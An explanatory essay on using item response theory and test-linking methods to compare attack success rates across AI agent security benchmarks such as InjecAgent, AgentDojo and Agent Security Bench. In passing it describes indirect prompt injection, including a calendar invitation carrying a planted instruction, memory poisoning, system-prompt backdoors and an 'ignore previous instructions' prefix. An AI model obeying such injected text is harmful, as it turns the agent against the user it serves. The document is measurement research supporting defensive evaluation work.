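# Can item response theory put different agent security benchmarks on one common scale?

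## What attack success rates measure, and how item response theory works

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses, step by step, which tools to use to carry out a task. Agents read email, web pages and files in which attackers can hide instructions, and the agent may follow them. Researchers have built dozens of benchmarks (sets of test cases with a scoring rule) to measure how often attacks on agents work. Most report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or cases in which the attacker reaches the goal under the benchmark's own rule.

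Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, which has a similar problem. Pupils sit different exams, and a mark depends on the questions as well as on the pupil. IRT is a family of statistical models that estimate the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions separately. Applied to agents, it would estimate each system's resistance to attack and each attack's difficulty. Two systems could then turn out to be equally resistant even if one had an ASR of 10% on one benchmark and the other had an ASR of 50% on a different benchmark.

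### Agents and prompt injection

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a set of tools and a context. The tools are software functions that do things like search the web or send an email. The context is a running record of the developer's instructions, the user's request, and each tool call with its result. The software around the model is called a scaffold. At every step, the scaffold passes the whole context to the model, which either names a tool to call or gives a final answer. If the model names a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context and starts the next step. The same model can behave quite differently in another scaffold, so a benchmark tests a *system*, which consists of the model, its scaffold, its prompt and any defence.

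A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, any part of which can influence its next action. Conventional software keeps code separate from data. For example, an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that nothing an attacker writes there runs as a program. Kim and colleagues identify the lack of this separation in language models as the root cause of *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in the input or data an agent reads. The injection is *indirect* when the instructions are in third-party content such as an email or a web page.

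In one user task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the user asks how many appointments there are on a given day and what they are about. Suppose an outsider has sent the user an invitation for that day, with a line in the description telling the reader to add an event called "Team lunch" on Friday before doing anything else. When the agent calls its calendar tool, that line enters its context along with the day's entries. The agent reports the appointments if it withstands the attack, but creates the lunch event if it falls for it. Afterwards, a short function checks the calendar for the new event. This example is harmless, and AgentDojo's real attacker goals range from sending a generic email to passing on a two-factor authentication code, but the mechanics are the same.

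In IRT, a scored test case is called an *item*. Here, an item consists of the user task, the injected instruction, the wording that carries the instruction, and the success check. Changing any of these can make the attack easier or harder to withstand.

### Five benchmarks and their scoring rules

Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task in an application area with every attacker goal in that area, which gave 629 cases in the first version. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to cover many kinds of attack, including some that tamper with an agent's memory or with the developer's instructions. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, combines 21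 attacker goals with two benign tasks and two injection templates, which makes 84 combinations. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers users who openly ask an agent to do harm.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Denominator | Attacker | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Agent calls the harmful tool; for data theft, it must also send the data on | Valid outputs (a second rate uses all outputs) | Outsider who writes into content that a tool returns | A single simulated tool response |
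| AgentDojo | Code finds the attacker's goal achieved in the environment | Pairs of user task and attacker goal | Outsider who writes into content that a tool returns | Simulated email, banking, travel and Slack applications that keep their state |
| Agent Security Bench | Agent uses the attacker's tools | All attacked tasks | Varies: may alter the user's prompt, tool output, memory or system prompt, and may add tools | Ten scenarios with simulated tools |
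| WASP | Intermediate: agent is diverted at any point. End-to-end: agent completes the attacker's goal | Attack cases | Outsider who posts on the site | Simulated GitLab and Reddit sites |
| AgentHarm | No yes/no rule: a harm score with partial credit | Harmful tasks (110 basic, 440 with variants) | The user | Synthetic tools |

Some of these differences matter more than the table suggests. InjecAgent assumes that the agent has already made the right tool call and received the poisoned response, and scores only what the agent does next. An agent that would never have opened the poisoned review gets no credit for avoiding it. InjecAgent also excludes malformed outputs from its main rate, which is reasonable because they don't show whether the agent resisted the attack. However, the main results include every agent with more than half its outputs valid, so for an agent near that limit, the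 rate over all outputs would be about half the published one.

Results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to ignore injected instructions, reports 949 pairs for AgentDojo, while Debenedetti and colleagues had 629. It also runs them with a defence that repeats the user's prompt, so its results come from a different system as well as a larger test.

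Agent Security Bench shows that a single overall attack success rate (ASR) can hide large differences between types of attack. Across 13 models, Zhang and colleagues found average ASRs of 7.92% for memory poisoning, 27.55% for indirect injection, 72.68% for direct injection into the user's prompt and 84.30% for a mixture of methods. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the ASR ranged from 10% for memory poisoning to 100% for a backdoor planted in the system prompt.

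AgentHarm differs from the other benchmarks because no third party is involved and the sensible response is usually to refuse the user. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and found their metrics incompatible. They put direct misuse and indirect injection in separate risk categories. AgentHarm is also scored differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a hand-written rubric to check whether the agent called the right functions, in the right order, with the right arguments, and they award credit for each check passed. They track refusals separately. An average score of 50% could mean that the agent completed half of the tasks or half of each task.

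### Many rates under one name

These five are representative of the field. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined 86 papers on threats to agents and found that 66 report ASR or an equivalent success or harm score as their main result. Only 19 of the 66 also report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack. The papers used 124 distinct benchmarks or datasets, 93 of which appear in only one paper.

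Papers measure attack success in different ways. Shahriar and colleagues list an injection success rate, which counts malicious records that enter an agent's memory whether or not the agent acts on them, and an ensemble rate, which counts a success if any of several reworded prompts works. They also list retrieval, intermediate, targeted and end-to-end attack success rates (ASRs), which are taken at different points in the agent's run, as well as non-denial rate, harm score and leak velocity. They found a task completion rate, which measures usefulness, reported as a security result. Many papers use different denominators or don't state them. Kim and colleagues add two measures of their own, an Attacked Task Rate and a Secure Utility Rate.

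An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which event counts as a success. In WASP, the intermediate ASR, which measures how often an agent starts to obey the attacker, reaches 85.7%. The end-to-end ASR, which measures how often the agent completes the attacker's task, reaches only 16.7%, because agents often get sidetracked before completing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts the intermediate event as a success, to be cautious, so its ASR is not comparable with another paper's end-to-end ASR. Even identical ASRs can measure different things. Shahriar and colleagues point out that Agent Security Bench and an unrelated study of action hijacking both report an average ASR of exactly 84.30%, for different events over different populations.

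*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable more carefully than any other account I know.

Their examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request, but the argument also applies to attacks on agents. An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of attacker goals and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are worth comparing if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and if each ASR estimates its probability well (measurement validity).

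Both conditions fail in published work. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak scored 89% with 392 tries per prompt, while an established one scored 31% with a single try. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries. To illustrate the second condition, they describe two systems that both truly fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes a different mix of false alarms and misses on each system, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. They add that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless someone logged the results in fine detail. IRT also needs that detail, because it works from individual responses and cannot start from an average.

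### Resistance and difficulty

Even with a flawless judge and an agreed definition of success, an ASR depends on which attacks are in the test. It is an average over items, so adding weak attacks lowers it. IRT models each system's response to each item and derives the average from those responses.

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each system one number, θ (theta), and each item one number, b, and only the gap between them matters:

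P(withstands) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's *resistance*, and a higher θ means the system is harder to attack. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the resistance at which a system withstands the item half the time. Difficulty is defined from the defender's side, so a high b means a strong attack. The chance of withstanding the item rises to 73% when θ exceeds b by 1, 90% when it exceeds b by 2.2, and 95% when it exceeds b by 3. Both are measured in *logits*, which are logarithms of the odds, so each extra logit of resistance multiplies the odds of withstanding the item by about 2.7.

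Analysts can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from test results. They run many systems on many items, record a 1 where the system withstands the item and a 0 where it does not, and look for the values of θ and b that make all the results most probable. This step is called *calibration*. An item that nearly every system withstands gets a low b, and a system that withstands items that defeat most others gets a high θ.

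Item response theory works fairly well for ordinary language-model tests. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted Rasch models to 183 language models on 22 capability and safety datasets with over 78,000 questions, then predicted responses they had held back. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the fitted model assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. However, each response was a single answer to a single question. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement lists agents as an open challenge, partly because it is unclear what the "item" and the "response" are when a run has many steps and the environment changes during it.

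Truong and colleagues also found that IRT changes the results very little on a single test. On a dataset of online comments, the correlation between Rasch ability and plain average score was 0.99. This follows from the model because, when every system faces the same items, the number of items a system withstands contains all the information in the data about its θ. Any benefit must therefore come from comparing systems that faced different items.

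The two-parameter model relaxes one assumption, that all items are equally good at telling systems apart:

P(withstands) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new number, a, is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of withstanding the attack rises with resistance. A system one logit above an item's difficulty withstands the attack 88% of the time if a = 2, but only 62% of the time if a = 0.5. An attack whose outcome depends largely on luck, such as whether the agent happens to open the poisoned file, would have a low a. With this extra parameter, a simple count of items withstood is no longer enough to estimate a system's resistance, because results on items with a high a carry more weight.

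Both models still imply that, as long as a is positive, a system with higher θ has the better chance on every item. Apart from random variation, two systems should therefore come out in the same order on any set of attacks. Agent Security Bench contains a counterexample. GPT-4o had a lower ASR than GPT-4o-mini under direct injection (60.35% against 95.45%) but a higher one under indirect injection (62.45% against 44.55%). InjecAgent has a milder one. Zhan and colleagues ran all their cases a second time with a prefix telling the agent to ignore previous instructions. A GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use had a lower ASR than Anthropic's Claude-2 without the prefix (6.6% against 11.4%) but a higher one with it (7.1% against 3.4%). No single θ per system can reproduce either reversal. The model may need more than one kind of resistance, or a narrower set of attacks, before it fits.

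It is also unclear what θ would measure, because a system can withstand an attack either by recognising the injected text or by lacking the ability to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest weaker models' lack of ability as a reason. In Agent Security Bench, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19.01%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks when no attack was present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them and had an ASR of 56.44%. An IRT model fitted only to attack outcomes would rate Mixtral as more resistant. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial remedy in AgentDojo, where evaluators can give the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user wanted it, and see whether the agent can do it.

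### How much an item reveals

Some items say more about a system than others. An attack that everyone withstands is nearly useless for ranking strong systems, and so is one that nobody withstands. IRT puts a number on this, the item's *information* at a given resistance:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of withstanding. With a = 1, information peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 90% and to about 0.01 at 99%. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that a system withstands half the time therefore fix its resistance to within a standard error of 0.2 logits. With a hundred items that it withstands 90% of the time the error is 0.33, and at 99% it is a full logit.

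Truong and colleagues used this to choose questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration, by always picking the most informative next question. Over the first 200 questions, the estimates were closer to the full-test result than with random picks. Good defences push the ASR towards zero, where the formula shows that items give little information. Kim and colleagues brought their Attacked Task Rate on AgentDojo down to zero. If a system withstands every item, the most probable θ is infinite, and the data can only support a lower bound.

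The formula assumes that the responses are unrelated once θ is known, which looks doubtful for benchmarks that pair every task with every attack. The 240 office-work cases in the first version of AgentDojo come from 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals. If a system is immune to one of those goals, all 40 items with that goal have the same result, and the true error is larger than the formula gives.

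### One resistance, two rates

Suppose a system has resistance θ = 1.0 and every item has discrimination a = 1. On a benchmark whose items all have difficulty b = −1.2, the gap θ − b is 2.2 logits, so the system withstands 90% of attacks and its ASR is 10%. On a second benchmark whose items all have b = 1.0, the gap is zero and the ASR is 50%. The system's resistance is the same in both cases, so the difference in ASR comes entirely from the difficulty of the items.

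Attack success rates can even rank systems in the wrong order. A more resistant system, at θ = 2.0, that faced only items at b = 3.0 would have an ASR of 73% and would look far worse than the first system did on the easy benchmark. Retries also raise the ASR. If an attack succeeds against a system 10% of the time, ten independent tries succeed at least once 65% of the time. For that system, allowing ten tries is equivalent to raising b by about 2.8 logits, although the attack itself is unchanged.

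The example works because it places both sets of items on one scale from the start, but real benchmarks do not come with a shared scale. The formula uses only the gap θ − b, so adding 5 to every resistance and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and each calibration has to choose its own zero. A θ of 1.0 from InjecAgent therefore may not represent the same resistance as a θ of 1.0 from AgentDojo. To join the two scales, analysts need something the benchmarks have in common, such as systems tested on both or items included in both, and some reason to think that both benchmarks measure the same thing.

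Estimates of θ from two benchmarks can be compared if a single conversion between their scales, the same for every system, makes the estimates agree within their errors. This must also hold for systems that were not used to work out the conversion.

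## Theory: when two tests can share a scale

Adding the same number to every resistance and every difficulty leaves the predictions of an item response model unchanged. In the two-parameter model, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Choose any positive number m and any number k, and make three replacements:

θ → mθ + k,  b → mb + k,  a → a/m

The chance of withstanding an item depends only on a(θ − b), and there the replacements cancel out:

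(a/m) × [(mθ + k) − (mb + k)] = (a/m) × m(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

Every probability stays the same, so no amount of data can determine which version is right. In the Rasch model, setting a = 1 for every item fixes the unit, so only the zero point is left to choose.

Linking two test scales is similar to converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. A straight-line formula converts one temperature scale into the other. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of a report to the US Congress, uses this comparison but adds that a temperature conversion is exact, while a link between two tests is always an estimate.

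Calibration software has to set a zero and a unit for the ability scale, and it often bases them on the group that took the test. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) describes a program that sets the group's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A system's θ then only shows how it compares with the other systems in the same run. Suppose one team calibrates InjecAgent on 2023 models and another calibrates AgentDojo on 2026 models. If the newer models are more resistant on average, a θ of zero on AgentDojo means more resistance than a θ of zero on InjecAgent.

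If the two benchmarks measure the same resistance, a single m and a single k convert one scale into the other, and linking means estimating m and k.

### Linking through common items

The simplest methods use *anchors*, here items that appear in both benchmarks. An anchor's difficulty comes out as one number on scale A and another on scale B, and the two sets of numbers show how the scales relate. *Mean/sigma linking* chooses m and k so that the converted difficulties from B have the same mean and standard deviation as those from A:

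m = SD(b on A) / SD(b on B)
k = mean(b on A) − m × mean(b on B)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on scale A and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on scale B. Neighbouring anchors are 1 apart on A and 2 apart on B, so the standard deviation on A is half as large and m = 0.5. The means are 0 and 0.5, so k = 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The link is

θ_A = 0.5 θ_B − 0.25

and a system with a resistance of 1.5 on scale B has a resistance of 0.5 on scale A.

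The same formula converts the difficulty of every other item on B, and dividing by m converts its discrimination. An item with b = 0.5 and a = 0.8 on scale B has b = 0 and a = 1.6 on scale A. The system at 1.5 on scale B is at 0.5 on scale A. Its chance of withstanding the item is 69% on either scale, because 0.8 × (1.5 − 0.5) and 1.6 × (0.5 − 0) both equal 0.8.

*Mean/mean linking* gets the unit m from the anchors' average discriminations instead. If these are 0.6 on B and 1.2 on A, then m = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and k follows from the mean difficulties as before. This avoids the standard deviation, which a single extreme difficulty can inflate. However, according to Cook and Eignor, practitioners mostly rely on difficulties because these are the most stable of the estimates. On a Rasch scale, the analyst only needs to find the shift k. In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 common items have a mean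 difficulty of 0.76 in one calibration and 0.43 in the other, so the analyst adds 0.33 to every difficulty and ability in the second.

To serve as an anchor between two agent benchmarks, a test case has to be copied whole, with its environment and success check, and run in the same scaffold. If someone copies only the injected instruction from InjecAgent into an AgentDojo inbox, the user task, the surrounding tools and the success check all change, and any of these can change the difficulty.

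*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives the usual advice for school tests that the anchor set should have at least 20 items or 20% of the test, and should resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. For the 629 cases in the first version of AgentDojo, 20% would be about 126 cases. These would also have to cover many attacker goals, since 126 variations on a few goals would give little information about the other goals.

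### Matching curves and calibrating together

Mean/sigma and mean/mean linking compare item parameters, but items with different parameters can behave almost identically. For example, one attack might have a = 1 and b = 3, and another a = 1.2 and b = 2.7. For systems with θ between −1 and 1, the chances of withstanding the two attacks differ by at most about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell the two sets of parameters apart from such systems' results. The same anchor could therefore get a difficulty of 3 in one calibration and 2.7 in the other by chance, and the gap would distort a mean/sigma link.

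Two methods named after their inventors, Haebara and Stocking-Lord, compare the curves instead. Both start with trial values of m and k and use them to convert the anchors' parameters from B to A. Each anchor then has two curves of P(withstands) against θ, one from the original A parameters and one from the converted B parameters. The Haebara method takes the gap between an anchor's two curves at a series of θ values, squares each gap, and adds up the squares over all anchors:

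Haebara: Σ_θ Σ_i [P_i,A(θ) − P_i,B→A(θ)]²

A computer adjusts m and k until this sum is as small as possible. The Stocking-Lord method adds up the anchors' curves first, which gives the number of anchors that a system at θ should withstand, and then squares the gap between the two totals:

Stocking-Lord: Σ_θ [Σ_i P_i,A(θ) − Σ_i P_i,B→A(θ)]²

With Stocking-Lord, an anchor that looks too easy on B can offset one that looks too hard, whereas with Haebara both errors add to the sum. This offsetting does no harm when the errors are random, but it can hide two anchors that really behave differently on the two benchmarks. In the worked example with three anchors, both methods would return m = 0.5 and k = −0.25 if the discriminations also fitted exactly, because the two sets of curves would then coincide.

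*Concurrent calibration* fits one model to the responses from both benchmarks, so no conversion is needed. The responses go into a single table, with blanks where a system was not tested on an item. Each anchor has one difficulty and one discrimination across both benchmarks, which ties the other items to the same scale. If different systems were tested on each benchmark, the model has to let average resistance differ between the two groups. Otherwise, a difference between the groups will look like a difference between the items.

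*Fixed-parameter calibration* holds the anchors at their existing values on scale A and estimates values only for the new items. It suits a growing bank of attacks because adding new attacks doesn't change the old results. However, any error in the old values carries over to the new items. Lee and Ban (2007) describe concurrent calibration, fixed-parameter calibration, and separate calibration followed by Stocking-Lord as three ways to reach a common scale.

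I think separate calibration is the better starting point for agent benchmarks, because nobody yet knows how stable anchor difficulties are across them. The analyst can plot each anchor's difficulty on B against its difficulty on A and look for points far from the line that links the two scales. Concurrent calibration estimates a single difficulty for each anchor, so finding a bad one takes an extra check.

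### When an anchor misleads

All these methods assume that the IRT model fits both benchmarks. Part of that assumption is *unidimensionality*, meaning that a single θ per system accounts for all systematic differences between systems. Cook and Eignor treat this, or a close approximation to it, as a requirement for IRT equating. The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in Agent Security Bench suggests that a scale covering both direct and indirect injection would not meet this requirement.

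Another part is *local independence*, which means that results on different items are unrelated once θ is known. This is already doubtful within AgentDojo, which reuses each attacker goal across many tasks. Under local independence, a system with a 90% chance of withstanding each of two attacks should withstand both 81% of the time. But if both attacks ask for the same bank transfer, and both results depend on whether the system recognises that request, it could withstand both up to 90% of the time. The second attack would then add almost no evidence.

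The third problem is *differential item functioning* (DIF), where an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. Suppose the third anchor in the worked example imitates the tool-call format of one developer's models, and those models make up most of the systems tested on B. These models fail the item more often than other systems of equal resistance, so its estimated difficulty on B is 3.5 instead of 2.5. Mean/sigma linking now gives m ≈ 0.40 and k ≈ −0.33, and the same system at 1.5 on scale B converts to 0.26 on scale A instead of 0.5.

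One bad anchor does less damage among twenty than among three, which is one reason for the advice on length. Moses also recommends screening anchors for DIF and dropping those that fail. An anchor's difficulty can also change over time, for example when developers train their models against a published attack.

### The same systems on both tests

The same systems can be tested on two benchmarks that share no items. Psychologists call this a single-group design, and it has well-known drawbacks when the test-takers are people. The National Research Council notes that they may be tired by the time they take the second test, that the first test may hint at answers to the second, and that a long time may pass between the two. To deal with order effects, researchers sometimes give half the group the tests in the opposite order.

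An AI model can take every test without tiring or learning from one to the next, because its weights stay the same while it runs and each case normally starts with an empty context. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) connects this "infinite stamina" with the great length of AI benchmarks. Some systems can still change between tests, such as an agent whose memory persists between cases or a hosted model that its developer updates.

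Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, show that the approach works for large benchmarks. Calibrating thousands of questions in a single run was too slow, so they split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions, calibrated each subset separately, and joined the results with mean/sigma linking. More than 3,000 models had answered every question, so the models served as the anchor. But the linked subsets came from the same benchmark, so one can reasonably expect them to measure much the same thing.

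That expectation needs evidence when the benchmarks differ, and computing the link provides none. For example, five systems could have resistances of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on benchmark A and the same values in reverse order on benchmark B. The means and standard deviations are equal, so the link is θ_A = θ_B, yet the most resistant system on A is the least resistant on B. Software that sets the group's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 will produce this agreement for any two benchmarks run on the same systems, whatever the benchmarks measure. Common items give some protection, because each one has to fit the same model as the rest of A and the rest of B.

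An analyst with a common-system link should therefore check whether the two benchmarks order systems in the same way, usually starting with the correlation between the two sets of θ. Random error lowers this correlation, so the National Research Council suggests also looking at a value corrected for the tests' reliabilities. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. The corrected value is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.85.

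Even a very high correlation between two tests is not enough to put them on one scale. Moses and Dorans studied links between school districts' average scores on different tests. Moses recounts that the conversion differed from state to state even where the correlation was 0.98 or higher. The correlation also depends on which systems are sampled. A sample that mixes old, undefended models with new, heavily defended ones could produce a high correlation between almost any two security benchmarks, because the two kinds of system differ so much.

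### Degrees of linking

Psychometricians classify links between tests by how much they allow users to conclude. Mislevy in 1992 and Linn in 1993 proposed influential schemes, which Holland and Dorans (2006) reworked in *Linking and Equating*. The terminology still varies. The National Research Council uses "calibration" for both a kind of link and the fitting of items, while Moses avoids using it to name a link because it is ambiguous. The table combines these accounts.

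| Link | What the tests have in common | Usual method | What the linked scores allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Blueprint, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Align the two score distributions or IRT scales | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration, as a kind of link | Framework, but not length, difficulty or reliability | Put all items on one IRT scale | Comparison on one scale, with a different margin of error for each test |
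| Concordance | Similar content and use, and a group that took both | Match the two score distributions | Comparison within the kind of group studied |
| Projection | A group that took both; the tests may measure different things | Regression | Prediction for similar test-takers, with a stated error |
| Moderation | Neither specifications nor test-takers | Match distributions, or use expert judgement | Very general comparisons |

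Projection differs from the other links because it only works in one direction. Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 and are measured in standard deviations from the mean. A system that scores 2.0 on the first has a predicted score of 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4 on the second. But a system that scores 1.4 on the second has a predicted score of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 on the first, not 2.0. Each prediction moves towards the average, so a projected score can't be used in place of a real one.

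*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists five requirements for equating two tests. The tests must measure the same construct, or underlying ability, and they must be equally reliable. The conversion between their scores must be symmetric, so that going from X to Y and back returns the original score. It must also leave a test-taker of any given ability with no reason to prefer one test over the other (*equity*). Finally, it must be the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to compute it (*population invariance*).

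Not everyone agrees with the list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary published on the Rasch school's website, treats equal reliability as more a convenience than a requirement. Moses, by contrast, wants reliability to be high as well as equal, and adds a sixth requirement that both tests use the same conditions of measurement. He describes the whole list as an ideal that real tests rarely meet in full.

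Population invariance is the easiest of these to check with data. The analyst works out the conversion for everyone, then again for each subgroup, and compares the results. Dorans and Holland proposed a root-mean-square measure of the difference at a score x:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ_g w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y

Here e(x) is the converted score from the whole group, e_g(x) is the converted score from subgroup g, w_g is the subgroup's share of the whole, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on test Y. Suppose half the systems have an added defence. At some score on X, the conversion gives 0.5 for undefended systems, 0.1 for defended ones and 0.3 overall, with σ_Y = 1. The RMSD is then 0.2, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The practical problem is larger than this average suggests, because a defended and an undefended system with the same score on X differ by 0.4 on Y.

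### Two cases from school testing

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could cover them. The executive summary of the council's 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, concludes that a single scale for all the state and commercial tests was not feasible. Reducing the number of tests would not necessarily help unless the remaining ones were very similar. The summary also notes that a formula could link a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could say what the resulting scores meant.

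The council reviewed about a dozen earlier attempts. The most ambitious, the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, linked eight reading tests. It had 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils take two tests each, and used another 200,000 pupils to establish national norms. The tests had similar content, and the links were reasonably accurate. However, the relationships between tests differed across racial groups, and changes in the tests had made the study obsolete by the time it came out.

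Other links worked for averages but not for individuals. In North Carolina, 2,824 pupils answered state questions and questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of pupils across the country. The link predicted statewide results with modest error, but needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. A later study linked state mathematics tests to NAEP in four states, and the 95% confidence interval for a linked individual score was almost two standard deviations wide. Agent evaluators usually face the harder problem, because they want to compare individual systems rather than the averages of thousands.

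Test conditions also matter. In 1984, NAEP changed several things about how it measured reading, and the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Follow-up studies traced the drop to many small effects, none large enough to explain it alone. The differences between agent benchmarks are much larger than the changes NAEP made.

The concordance between the ACT and the SAT, the two main American college admissions tests, is a weaker link that people find useful. Analysts collect scores from students who took both tests without a long gap between them, then match the scores by percentile. For example, the ACT score that 80% of the group scored below corresponds to the SAT score that 80% scored below.

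Colleges use the resulting tables, but the two scores are not interchangeable. Moses explains that mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total in one such concordance. A student who is better at mathematics than at reading therefore tends to do better on the SAT than the table predicts, and the table differs between men and women and between racial groups. The same would happen with two injection benchmarks if data theft made up a quarter of the cases in one and half in the other. A defence aimed at data theft would help more on the second, so no single table would be right for systems both with and without it.

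Dorans proposed a minimum correlation of 0.866 for a concordance and recommended projection below that. Predicting one score from the other by regression leaves an error of √(1 − r²) standard deviations. At r = 0.866, regression reduces the error by 50% compared with guessing the average. The reduction is 41% at r = 0.81, the correlation Virginia found between two eighth-grade mathematics tests, and only 13% at r = 0.5.

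### What two injection benchmarks could meet

InjecAgent and AgentDojo are a natural pair to try because in both, an outsider injects text into content that a tool returns. But InjecAgent tests how an agent reacts to one prepared tool response, while an attack in AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent reaches the injected text and then completes the attacker's goal. AgentDojo scores therefore depend more on the agent's competence. The wide gap between WASP's intermediate and end-to-end ASRs shows how large this effect can be.

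Evaluators could reduce the difference by counting only AgentDojo runs in which the agent read the injection, and by scoring the agent's first wrong tool call. AgentHarm is a worse candidate for a shared scale because refusing a harmful user is a different skill from ignoring text from a third party. It is often hard to tell from documentation whether two benchmarks measure the same skill. Federiakin finds that only a handful of AI benchmarks state what they measure as clearly as social science tests do.

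Equal conditions are easier to arrange, because one evaluator can run both benchmarks with the same scaffold, system prompt, attack wording and number of tries. Published results rarely match in this way. For example, *Meta-SecAlign* reports AgentDojo results with an extra defence switched on. Symmetry is easier still, because every linking method described here except projection is symmetric or nearly so.

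Equal reliability is hard to achieve, even when two benchmarks have the same number of items. Suppose each has 100 independent items with discrimination a = 1, all at difficulty −1.2 in the first benchmark and 1.0 in the second. For a system with a resistance of 3.4, the standard error is 1.0 logits on the first and 0.36 on the second. The easier benchmark is nearly useless for measuring such a strong system, and it would need about eight times as many items to match the harder one's precision.

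Unequal reliability also breaks equity. The National Research Council repeats testing lore that someone who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test and hope for a lucky score. The developer of a weak agent has the same incentive. California once considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked commercial tests. Many feared that districts would pick whichever test suited their curriculum, since high scores could earn money, and the state settled on a single test. AI developers already choose which security benchmarks to report, and a published conversion table might encourage them to choose the most flattering one.

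Population invariance has to be tested with data. The obvious groups to compare are systems with and without added defences, systems from different developers, and older and newer models. More data won't fix a failure of invariance. If the link is estimated from undefended models and defended models follow a different one, every converted score for a defended model will be wrong in the same direction.

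Even if all of this went well, two benchmarks with ASRs of 10% and 50% for the same system would differ too much in difficulty to be equated. Cook and Eignor stress that equating corrects small differences in difficulty between versions of one test. They add that many practitioners wrongly expect IRT to equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. True equating is realistic for two versions of one benchmark. For example, a team could write 1,200 cases to one specification, split them randomly into two halves, publish one and keep the other secret.

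A link between different benchmarks could at best be a calibration. That would still be enough to answer the practical question, because an analyst could convert an ASR on one benchmark into a resistance and then into an expected ASR on the other. If all items have a = 1 and the second benchmark is 2.2 logits harder to resist, ASRs of 1%, 10% and 50% on the first correspond to 8%, 50% and 90% on the second. An observed ASR of 0% has no single equivalent, because it only sets a lower bound on resistance.

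If the benchmarks measure related but different things, evaluators can still use projection, which predicts a system's result on one benchmark from its result on the other. Suppose they run many systems on a cheap benchmark and an expensive one, convert the ASRs to logits, and find a correlation of 0.8. If results on the expensive benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.8²) × 1.5 = 0.9 logits. A system with a predicted ASR of 20% would then have a 95% range from about 4% to 59%. Such a prediction might help an evaluator decide which systems to run on the expensive benchmark first, but it is far too imprecise to replace running them.

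## Simulation studies: how many systems and items the estimates need

Linking formulas use item difficulties, which analysts have to estimate from however many systems they have. They may have thousands of pupils to calibrate a school test, but an agent security benchmark might have results for 30 systems on 1,000 attacks. Real results can't show how far off the estimates are, because nobody knows the true difficulties.

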